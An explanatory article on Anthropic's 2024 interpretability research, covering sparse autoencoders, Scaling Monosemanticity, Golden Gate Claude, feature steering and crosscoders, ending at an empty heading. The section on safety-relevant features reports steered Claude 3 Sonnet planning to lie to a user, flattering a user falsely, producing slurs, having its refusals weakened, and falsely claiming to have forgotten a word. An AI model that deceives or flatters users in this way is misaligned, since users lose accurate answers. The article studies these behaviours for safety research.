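# Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024: Scaling Monosemanticity and Crosscoders

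## Sparse autoencoders and the monthly updates of 2024

The Transformer Circuits Thread is a website where Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, publishes its interpretability team's work. The team studies which concepts a language model represents while it reads a text, and how it gets from those concepts to the next word. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), the team had 17 members that spring and estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions.

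The Thread's full papers report finished experiments at length. Between January and September 2024, the team also posted eight batches of short notes, the Circuits Updates, and asked readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting, from "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments for a few minutes". The caution was warranted, because the team took back several of the year's findings within weeks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still opens with the same request. A few longer pieces from the end of 2024 fall between the papers and the updates, and the Thread's index lists them as "preliminary notes".

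In October 2023, the team's paper *Towards Monosemanticity* extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, which is much smaller than any model people use. The paper left open whether the method would work on a large model, and the monthly updates start from that question.

### From activations to features

A transformer, the kind of network behind Claude and similar models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a running vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, and a block of artificial neurons, called the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. The numbers the model computes at any of these points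 are called its activations.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and these directions are almost perpendicular to one another. High-dimensional space has room for many such directions, because two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√d, which is under 2% for 4,096 dimensions. These small overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes of polysemanticity, including features that are exactly perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons.

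A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to recover these directions from the activations alone, with nobody telling it which concepts to look for. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and assigns a strength to every feature in a very large set. The function ReLU turns negative values into zero:

f(x) = ReLU(Ex + b)

The decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's own vector dᵢ, the decoder vector, and adds everything up to rebuild the original:

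x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + c

Training adjusts the matrix E, the vectors dᵢ and the offsets b and c to make this loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes every active feature, which pushes most strengths to zero. The resulting set of features is a dictionary, and the procedure is called dictionary learning.

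The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector, ‖dᵢ‖, because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty just by rescaling. If the penalty counted only the strengths fᵢ, halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector would halve the penalty while reconstructing exactly the same activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* prevented this by fixing every decoder vector at length one. The version above, from Anthropic's April update, lets the lengths vary and penalizes the product of strength and length, which such rescaling doesn't change. Tom Conerly and colleagues thought this was the most important change they had made since the 2023 paper.

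When two reconstructions are equally accurate, the penalty makes training favour the one whose feature strengths have the smaller sum. For example, a two-dimensional space might have three feature directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.5, 2) can be reconstructed exactly from the first two at strengths 1.5 and 2, which sum to 3.5, or from the third alone at strength 2.5. With λ = 5, the penalty is 17.5 for the two features and 12.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

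(Strictly, the cheapest option in this tiny space is no feature at all. Leaving the vector unexplained costs only 1.5² + 2² = 6.25. Real activations are much longer. The April recipe scales them to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions the cost of silence is around 4,096.)

The sparsity penalty still pulls active features towards zero. For a single feature pointing in the same direction as x, the loss is lowest when the feature's strength is λ/2 below the correct value. Active features therefore come out too weak, an effect the updates call shrinkage.

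### Training larger dictionaries

By the end of 2023 another researcher, Smith, had found readable features in a six-layer transformer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) reported similar results on the team's own eight-layer transformer and set the team's priorities for the coming months. Adam Jermyn and colleagues had trained SAEs on the model's MLP activations. Features in the last layer resembled those of the one-layer model in that they fired on single tokens and predicted plausible next ones. In the middle layers the researchers found more abstract features, such as ones for violence or conflicts between people. They had searched for features relevant to safety, so the sample was not random, and they compared their labels to a biologist's field notes. Another note in the same batch reported preliminary features from models with billions of parameters. Many of these features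 fired on the same concept in several languages.

In very large autoencoders, more than half the features could end up dead, meaning they never fired over a large sample of text. In January, Anthropic's team tried to fix this with "ghost grads", an extra training signal that pushed dead features towards whatever the dictionary was failing to reconstruct. *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) traced the problem to the penalty, which was killing features before they had found a useful direction. It also reported a bug that had applied ghost grads to every feature at the start of training, and found that the bug had been helping. By *Circuits Updates* (March 2024), other changes to the training process meant that ghost grads no longer helped.

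Those other changes became the April recipe. Besides the new penalty, it ramps λ up from zero over the first 5% of training, to a default of 5, and runs for about 200,000 steps of 2,048 or 4,096 activations each. Fewer than 1% of features ended up dead, with no special remedy, and the team could train dictionaries of several million features without problems. For the residual stream of a four-layer model and a dictionary of 131,072 features, Anthropic reported these results:

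| λ | Features active per token | Normalised squared error | Model's performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The last column shows how much of the model's performance at predicting text remains when the reconstructed activations replace the real ones. At the default setting, about 33 of the 131,072 features are active on each token, and roughly a tenth of the performance is lost. Raising λ reduces the number of active features per token but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

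Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between more features and longer training. The compute a run needs grows with the product of the number of features and the length of training. They varied both on the four-layer model and recorded the lowest loss they could reach for each budget. Trends of this kind, known as scaling laws, let a team choose the settings of a large run by extrapolating from smaller ones, which is important if the next target is a commercial model. They judged the runs by training loss because there was no gold standard. They warned that a lower loss does not always mean more useful features, and that the relationship might break down at sufficient scale.

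### Whether the model uses the features

A feature can be easy to interpret without affecting what the model does. Anthropic's March update tried using features as a shortcut to finding circuits, the chains of components that produce a given behaviour. Earlier researchers had studied how models recall an athlete's sport using about 1,500 names. Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones used one sentence, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", in an 18-layer model. For each feature active on "Jordan", they multiplied its strength by its estimated effect, per unit of strength, on the model's preference for "basketball" over "golf". One feature scored clearly highest, and the other texts on which it fired contained words such as "layup" and "point guard". They then found attention heads in later layers that turned this feature into basketball words.

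The basketball feature also works as a linear probe. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples of a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. An SAE's encoder provides thousands of such classifiers without labels, since each feature fires exactly when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2024) continued the work on circuits and confirmed an outside finding about "successor heads", attention heads that map 2 to 3 or Wednesday to Thursday. The best successor head in an 18-layer model did this for about 80% of the tokens tested.

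The basketball feature alone is weak evidence about a whole dictionary, which might consist largely of patterns that humans recognise but later layers ignore. Lindsey tested for this in the April update, using an SAE trained on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature he took a sample of the places where it fired, either set its strength to zero (ablation) or doubled it, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much worse the predictions became. For comparison he altered the activations by the same amount in other ways, including in random directions. He conceded that random directions are a weak control, because activations vary much more along some dimensions than others and an SAE will naturally learn the high-variance ones, so he also tried a stronger control. Changing the features worsened predictions significantly more than chance would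 predict. Lindsey called the results preliminary but took them as support for the idea that SAE features have an especially large effect on a model's output.

The worry about the control was justified. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) built a better one by generating artificial activations with the same mean and spread as real ones and using the difference between two of them as the direction. In GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model from OpenAI, all the SAE directions still affected the output more than uniformly random ones. Only some affected it more than the new baseline, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it used per token, and directions from sparser SAEs had larger effects. Lee's earlier post on the experiments also suggests why ablation did far more damage than doubling in Lindsey's test. Ablation subtracts part of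 the original activation, and directions that do this generally tend to disturb the output more.

Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than a random error of the same size did. The better baseline, which gives the random error a realistic distribution, closes much of that gap, although the match varies from layer to layer.

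A later LessWrong post, *Finding features in transformers*, reports less favorable results for SAEs. It tested contrastive directions, such as the average activation on Mandarin text minus the average on English text. These produced a response in later layers at much smaller sizes than SAE directions did, and the SAE directions behaved much like random ones. The April result therefore holds against arbitrary directions but is weaker against contrastive ones, which are a fairer comparison. It gives some reason to think that SAE features influence the model, but not much reason to think that they are the units in which the model computes.

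### Scoring features by machine

By mid-2024 there were also alternative designs, most of them meant to fix shrinkage. The team had tried its own fix in February, a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for strong activations and so does not shrink them. The metrics improved, often by a wide margin, but the features became much harder to interpret and many fired very often, so Anthropic put the idea aside. Google DeepMind's *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separated detecting whether a feature fires from estimating how strongly it fires. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k strongest features for each token, a design known as TopK. The June update covered both designs, according to a consultancy's summary, *Enterprise AI Analysis of Circuits Updates June 2024*.

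All of these could reconstruct activations better with equally few features. This did not guarantee that a person could understand the features, and nobody can examine hundreds of thousands of them by hand. Automated interpretability uses a language model to do this instead. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2024), Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Conerly described two tests that use this approach.

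The contrastive test starts from a list of about a hundred concepts, from photosynthesis to sham elections in a dictatorship. For each concept, a model writes one sentence that involves it and another that is as similar as possible without it. The researchers look for features that fire on only one of the two sentences. Claude then sees sample texts on which such a feature fired and picks which of the two sentences activated it. Random guessing would score 50%. The test targets a failure the team repeatedly saw, such as a "flower" feature that fires on a description of one flower but not another.

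The sort test gives Claude the examples that most strongly activate each of two features, then one further example, which Claude has to assign to the right feature. A feature that responds to many unrelated things will score poorly, and so will a pair of features whose meanings are too similar to tell apart.

Templeton and colleagues then compared six types of SAE on a medium-sized model, using Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, as the judge. Their standard dictionary had about 260,000 features. They first chose which scores to trust, keeping those that improved reliably as the training loss fell. This is slightly circular, since the tests were supposed to catch problems that the loss does not measure, and the team acknowledged relying on a strong prior belief that lower loss means better features. All the newer types beat the standard SAE, but the tests could not separate them from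 one another, and the team advised against reading anything into the small differences. The tanh penalty also performed well this time, without the troublesome features seen in February. The team's best guess was that the April recipe had fixed them, but it did not test this.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) replaced the April training recipe with one that uses the JumpReLU activation function, in which each feature is active only above its own threshold, learned during training. The new recipe uses a tanh sparsity penalty and adds a small penalty on inactive features to keep them from becoming permanently inactive.

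The August notes include another way to interpret a feature. Emmanuel Ameisen and Batson substituted a feature's decoder vector for X in "The meaning of the word X is" and had the model complete the sentence. A feature for "big" produced "big", and one for Michael Jordan produced "the greatest of all time" without naming him. The method worked less often on larger models.

### What the dictionaries miss

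Both August tests begin with a feature that has fired. The contrastive test can show that a feature misses some instances of its concept, but neither test measures how often a feature fires when its concept is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024) calls that rate sensitivity and distinguishes it from specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature fires. To measure sensitivity, Nicholas Turner and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for relevance to each of four concepts, then checked whether the matching features fired on the relevant ones. The features matched their labels only loosely, and several together seemed to cover a broad topic that the label had attributed to just one.

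Some concepts have no feature in the dictionary. Chris Olah, who leads the team, gave San Francisco as an example. A dictionary of 13 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet included some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there, and each neighbourhood must have a hundred or more of these. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer in the training text. Olah compared these missing features to dark matter. He said they may be the majority of all features, and may be impossible to extract unless dictionary learning becomes far more efficient.

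His companion note, "The Next Five Hurdles", surveyed the remaining obstacles to explaining a whole network. A year earlier he would have named superposition as the main problem, but researchers were now making progress on it. He was fairly optimistic about the other problems because they do not block one another, so different people can work on them in parallel. Cross-layer superposition, where several layers jointly represent a feature, was already on the team's list of open problems in January.

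Olah also loosened the definition of a feature in the July update. A concept such as the day of the week may need several dimensions rather than one direction, with midnight on Tuesday lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. He thought most interpretability work could adapt to this with little change, as long as features still add together and scaling a feature still makes it stronger.

Researchers who know in advance which rare concepts they care about can find features for them with less compute than it takes to train an enormous dictionary. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, but few were specific to biological weapons. Trenton Bricken and colleagues mixed synthetic text on the subject into an SAE's training data, and Anthropic's September update reports that features for pathogen modification and the dispersal of viral particles then appeared.

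## Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Golden Gate Claude

By April 2024, Anthropic's team had a recipe for training dictionaries with millions of features, but its detailed results still came from small research models. On 21 May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the recipe to the finished, finetuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model that Anthropic was then offering to customers.

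### Three dictionaries for one layer

The researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP activations, so working with it takes less compute. It also helps with cross-layer superposition because it adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that several of those layers build together should appear whole. The SAEs still can't fully capture a feature that later layers help to build, which the researchers considered a fundamental limitation.

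| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, each dictionary had fewer than 300 features active per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The April recipe had limited dead features at smaller scales, but almost two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

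The training data was plain text, with no images and no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers. Some features still respond to images, including a Golden Gate Bridge feature that fires on photographs of the bridge.

### Testing whether the features are readable

The first test used four features with obvious meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the same family, rated the text at about 1,000 places where the feature fired. The ratings measured how well the text matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text).

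The ratings were consistently high where the features fired strongly, but weak activations matched the features' descriptions less well. For example, the bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport feature, which covers trains, ferries and even wormholes, fires weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-hole to use.

These ratings measure specificity. The team had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity, but it ran a basic check using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge. The bridge feature was the most active on average in every language tested, including Korean and Greek.

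Four hand-picked features are unlikely to represent millions of others, so the researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Opus wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron from some of its activations, then used the explanation to predict activations it had not seen. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the features. The features also differed from individual neurons. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

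A later experiment shows that such scores prove little by themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, a language model could explain the random models' features about as well as those of the trained models. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word's usual representation, and the scores dropped to near chance.

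One explanation Heap and colleagues suggest is that language is already sparse, since any particular word or topic is rare, and a random network preserves this structure. But features in random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. They therefore recommend routinely comparing against random networks and measuring how abstract features are.

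The comparison with neurons still holds, because it was only about whether features or neurons are easier to interpret. But a feature that is easy to explain might reflect only the text, rather than anything the model has learned. Looking at features that track something no single word reveals helps rule that out.

### The code error feature

One such feature, 1M/1013764, comes from the smallest dictionary. It fired when Sonnet read a short Python function with the variable "right" misspelt as "rihgt". The researchers tested whether it responded to Python mistakes, to typos in general, or only to typos in code. It fired on the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in directions written in English. It also fired on a division by zero and on a function called with an invalid argument, neither of which involved a typo. They concluded that it represents a wide range of errors in code, although they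 suspect that other features cover other kinds.

All of this concerns what makes the feature fire. To find out whether it also affects Sonnet's output, they used feature steering, or clamping, which fixes a feature at a chosen strength while the model runs. They split the activation vector x into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. If the chosen strength is α, the result is:

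x′ = x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Only the component along the feature's direction dᵢ changes, and the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to explain stays the same. Scaling Monosemanticity makes this change at every token and lets the later layers run as usual. The paper gives the strength α as a multiple of the feature's highest value on the SAE's training data. A negative α pushes the activations the opposite way.

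When the researchers set the code error feature to three times its maximum activation, Sonnet produced an error message for a program with no errors. At minus five times the maximum, it gave a faulty program's output as if the bug had been fixed. When they also added `>>>`, Python's prompt for new input, Sonnet rewrote the function without the bug, though this result depended on details of the prompt.

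Another feature fires on functions that perform addition, including those that only call another function to do the adding. When this feature was set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet predicted that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3, and wrote that the function returns the sum.

Most of these effects required setting the feature to strengths it never reaches on ordinary text. Scaling Monosemanticity suggests this may be because related features normally fire together, while steering changes only one of them. At around 100 times the feature's normal maximum, the model typically breaks down and may repeat the same token forever.

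Setting a feature to zero is a more natural test, since it measures what the feature contributes at its ordinary strength. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off each active feature in turn. The five that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would go through. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so a list of the strongest features would have missed it. When they asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

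"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes the example as somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the method mainly found features for the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

### Which concepts get their own feature

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. To look for a concept's feature, they gave Sonnet a phrase naming the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any of the five features was specifically about that concept.

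They repeated this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. They found that in a dictionary with N live features, a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency is slightly below 1/N. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, that means a little less than once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the dictionary would need about a billion live features.

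This would take an enormous amount of compute. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute grows with the number of features times the amount of data, so going from 12 million live features to a billion, about 85 times as many, would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute. Scaling Monosemanticity suggests that finding all the features in all of Sonnet's layers would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

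The number of features in a dictionary is not a count of the concepts Sonnet represents. A combination of features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. Larger dictionaries also divide some concepts more finely. The single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary splits into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

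### Golden Gate Claude

In one of the paper's steering experiments, the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic turned this into a public demonstration on 23 May 2024 (*Timeline of Claude*), two days after the paper appeared. For 24 hours, visitors to the company's chat website could click a bridge logo to talk to a version of Sonnet with the feature turned up.

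Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) reported in *Golden Gate Claude* that when asked to name a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", partly because of the bridge's orange colour.

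Anthropic stressed that it had not given the model a hidden instruction to play a part or trained it further. It called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That is a fair description of the change inside the model, which affected a single direction. The effect on the answers was much less precise, since the model brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions. This was entertaining in a demonstration, but a practical steering tool would have to leave unrelated answers unchanged.

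### Features for deception, sycophancy and bias

The dictionaries also contain features for concepts that matter for safety, such as secrecy, betrayal, flattery, hatred and biological weapons. Steering with several of them had the expected effect. With a feature for sycophantic praise set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet congratulated a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", where it normally pointed out that the saying was old. With a secrecy feature at the same strength, Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that it planned to lie to the user.

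A feature for awareness of gender bias changed how Sonnet completed a sentence about a nurse. Sonnet used only female pronouns, then explained that people have historically seen nursing as a female profession. Turning up a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum made Sonnet alternate between racist abuse and self-condemnation, which the researchers found unnerving. Some features could also weaken the model's refusals.

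One experiment used steering to make the model more honest. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, but Sonnet claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. A feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Dictionary learning was useful here because the researchers would not have known in advance to look for the conflict feature.

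Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the fact that such features exist. Sonnet's training text contains many stories about traitors, flatterers and killer robots, so it would be surprising if the model didn't represent them. A model can also represent lying without lying itself. Asking Sonnet about itself activated features for ghosts, robots and people who insincerely answer "I'm fine", but a feature for dangerous AI might be active just because the model is explaining that it is harmless.

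"Scaling Monosemanticity" also says that it has not shown any of these features to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. It says the more important question is when the features activate, for example when someone is trying to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later studied part of this question in its work on classifiers built from features.

### How well steering works

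The paper's steering results are individual examples, and its comparison with other methods was small. The researchers took seven cases where steering with a feature had worked. For each, they built a simpler steering vector by subtracting the average activations on one or two unrelated texts from those on one or two relevant ones. The simpler vectors worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. "Scaling Monosemanticity" notes that with more examples, such methods might match or beat features.

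Anthropic tested steering more systematically that October. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined 29 features related to social bias and politics, using multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinions and general knowledge. Strengths between −5 and 5 did relatively little damage to the model's general knowledge, and this range was about the same for all 29 features. Beyond it, accuracy fell sharply. (If these strengths are on the same scale as the paper's, the Golden Gate setting of ten was well outside the safe range.)

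Within that range, the features often had the effects their labels suggested, but they also had others. Raising the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

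A feature for multiple perspectives and balance gave the most encouraging result, lowering the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3% without reducing accuracy on the test. Even so, Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet reliably make targeted changes. In limited experiments on the political questions, ordinary prompts had strengths and side effects similar to those of steering.

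On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, however, SAEs did worse than several simpler methods and far worse than prompting. The benchmark tests how well each method can work a given concept into the answers of Google's open Gemma 2 models. A language model scores every answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails completely on any of them scores zero.

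Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. They distinguished features that detect something in the input from features that promote something in the output, and found that few features do both well. For example, one feature fires on the word "primary", but steering hard with it makes the model repeat "school". Steering with a hair feature that strongly affects the output can make the model produce a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

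Their test for a useful feature is cheap. They turn the feature up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and check whether the words its decoder vector points towards become more likely. They then discard features that score poorly. The table compares their results with those from AxBench on two layers of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
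| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (a light form of finetuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, best features only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is right if measured against AxBench's own result. But their runs without any selection were already well above that result, so choosing better features accounts for only part of the gain. The last row also leaves out the features that failed the test, so it measures how well SAEs steer when a good feature is available, which is easier than steering towards any concept on a list.

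The same applies to a second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which argued that the features had poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several of the site's forums, SAEs then did as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but prompting was still better.

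Later work has continued to look for ways to pick features in advance. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking only the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best choice, and that adding related features can help, since a concept may be split across several. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that how tightly other decoder vectors cluster around a feature's partly predicts how hard the feature is to steer with, though less well in deeper layers.

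Steering is still not an obvious replacement for a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen call it "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research, for checking whether a feature's label is correct. Templeton and colleagues had used it similarly, since their main aim was to establish that features have the effects their labels suggest, rather than to improve steering.

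## Crosscoders: one set of features for several layers or two models

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet described a single layer of a single model. On 25 October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues proposed training one dictionary on several layers or two models at once, in a preliminary note on the Thread titled *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

### Why separate dictionaries fall short

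The note starts from two problems. One is cross-layer superposition, which had already limited the Sonnet dictionaries. Neighbouring layers add to the same residual stream, so two of them can work almost like halves of one wider layer. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it may build a feature partly in one layer and partly in the next.

The other problem is duplication. Once a model has computed a feature, it often stays in the residual stream for many layers, and a separate SAE for each layer finds it again. In the note's example, features 1 and 2 are present in five consecutive layers, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would produce 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features for three concepts. A diagram of how these features affect one another would consist mostly of arrows from a feature to its own copy in the next layer.

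A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per token, which all layers share. If xₗ is the activation vector at layer l, the encoder adds up evidence from every layer:

f(x) = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗxₗ + b)

Each layer has its own decoder, so feature i has a separate decoder vector dᵢₗ for each layer:

x̂ₗ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢₗ + cₗ

The loss is the SAE loss summed over layers:

L = Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖

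Earlier researchers had fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model, but they counted a feature as the same across layers only if it kept the same direction. In a crosscoder, a feature counts as the same if it fires on the same text, even if its direction changes between layers.

This basic version is acausal, because a feature's strength can depend on layers that come after the one where the model computes it. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to follow a computation step by step, so Lindsey and colleagues also tried versions that respect the order of the layers:

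| Version | What the encoder reads | What the decoders reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

### One crosscoder against 18 autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which means the layers share a lot of structure. But a crosscoder with F features takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with F features each. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

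The crosscoder looks better when the goal is to describe the whole model rather than each layer separately. A concept that lasts through ten layers then counts as one active feature instead of ten, and the crosscoder reached a given accuracy with far fewer active features.

The researchers hoped to save compute by limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, but found no window size that gave a particularly good trade-off. The weakly causal version fell between the SAEs and the full crosscoder in compute efficiency, and needed three to four times as many features as the full crosscoder to match its performance.

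Most crosscoder features had their largest decoder norm in one layer and faded on either side, often so gradually that the norm was still substantial in most of the model. Their decoder directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably, even between layers where the norm stayed large. So the residual stream does not simply carry these features along unchanged. A separate experiment on the input and output of an MLP suggests that this is partly because the MLP passes many features on in a different direction.

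Cross-layer superposition would make features grow gradually across layers, but this growth doesn't prove superposition, because one layer could produce a feature and the next could just amplify it.

A later result casts doubt on decoder norms as a measure of how many layers a feature involves. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four small open models. They zeroed the crosscoder's input from one layer at a time and measured how much each feature's strength changed. On a scale from 1 (the feature depends on a single layer) to 8 (it depends equally on all eight), the average was about 2, while the same calculation with decoder norms gave more than 7.

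Their test measures what the encoder reads, not where the concept is present, and a weakly causal crosscoder reads from one layer by design. Still, features that depended on one or two layers mostly tracked surface patterns such as digits, while those that depended on more tended to track concepts such as US states. Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the average by tying the layers' weights together and hiding random layers from the encoder during training.

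### From crosscoders to circuit tracing

The strictly causal version became the most influential. It builds on the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed to make circuits easier to find. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. It can therefore replace the MLP with a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. A strictly causal crosscoder also predicts the MLP outputs of later layers, and Anthropic calls it a cross-layer transcoder.

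Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder's features. For the 18-layer model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They had left out easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident.)

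Half is too low for a faithful copy, so to study a particular prompt they add the transcoder's errors back in and freeze the attention patterns. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, which they draw as a graph. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feeding into features for saying each word's first letter, which promote "DAG". The graphs do not explain why the model attends to those words, because the attention patterns are frozen.

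A replacement model can match the original's outputs without using the same mechanisms, and Lindsey and colleagues had warned that the causal explanation from a crosscoder probably differs from the model's own. Ameisen and colleagues checked by changing features in the original model, and the effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, since an early feature can write directly to every later layer. This happened in a toy model whose true circuit was known, and common sparsity penalties encouraged it. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

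### Comparing a model with its earlier self

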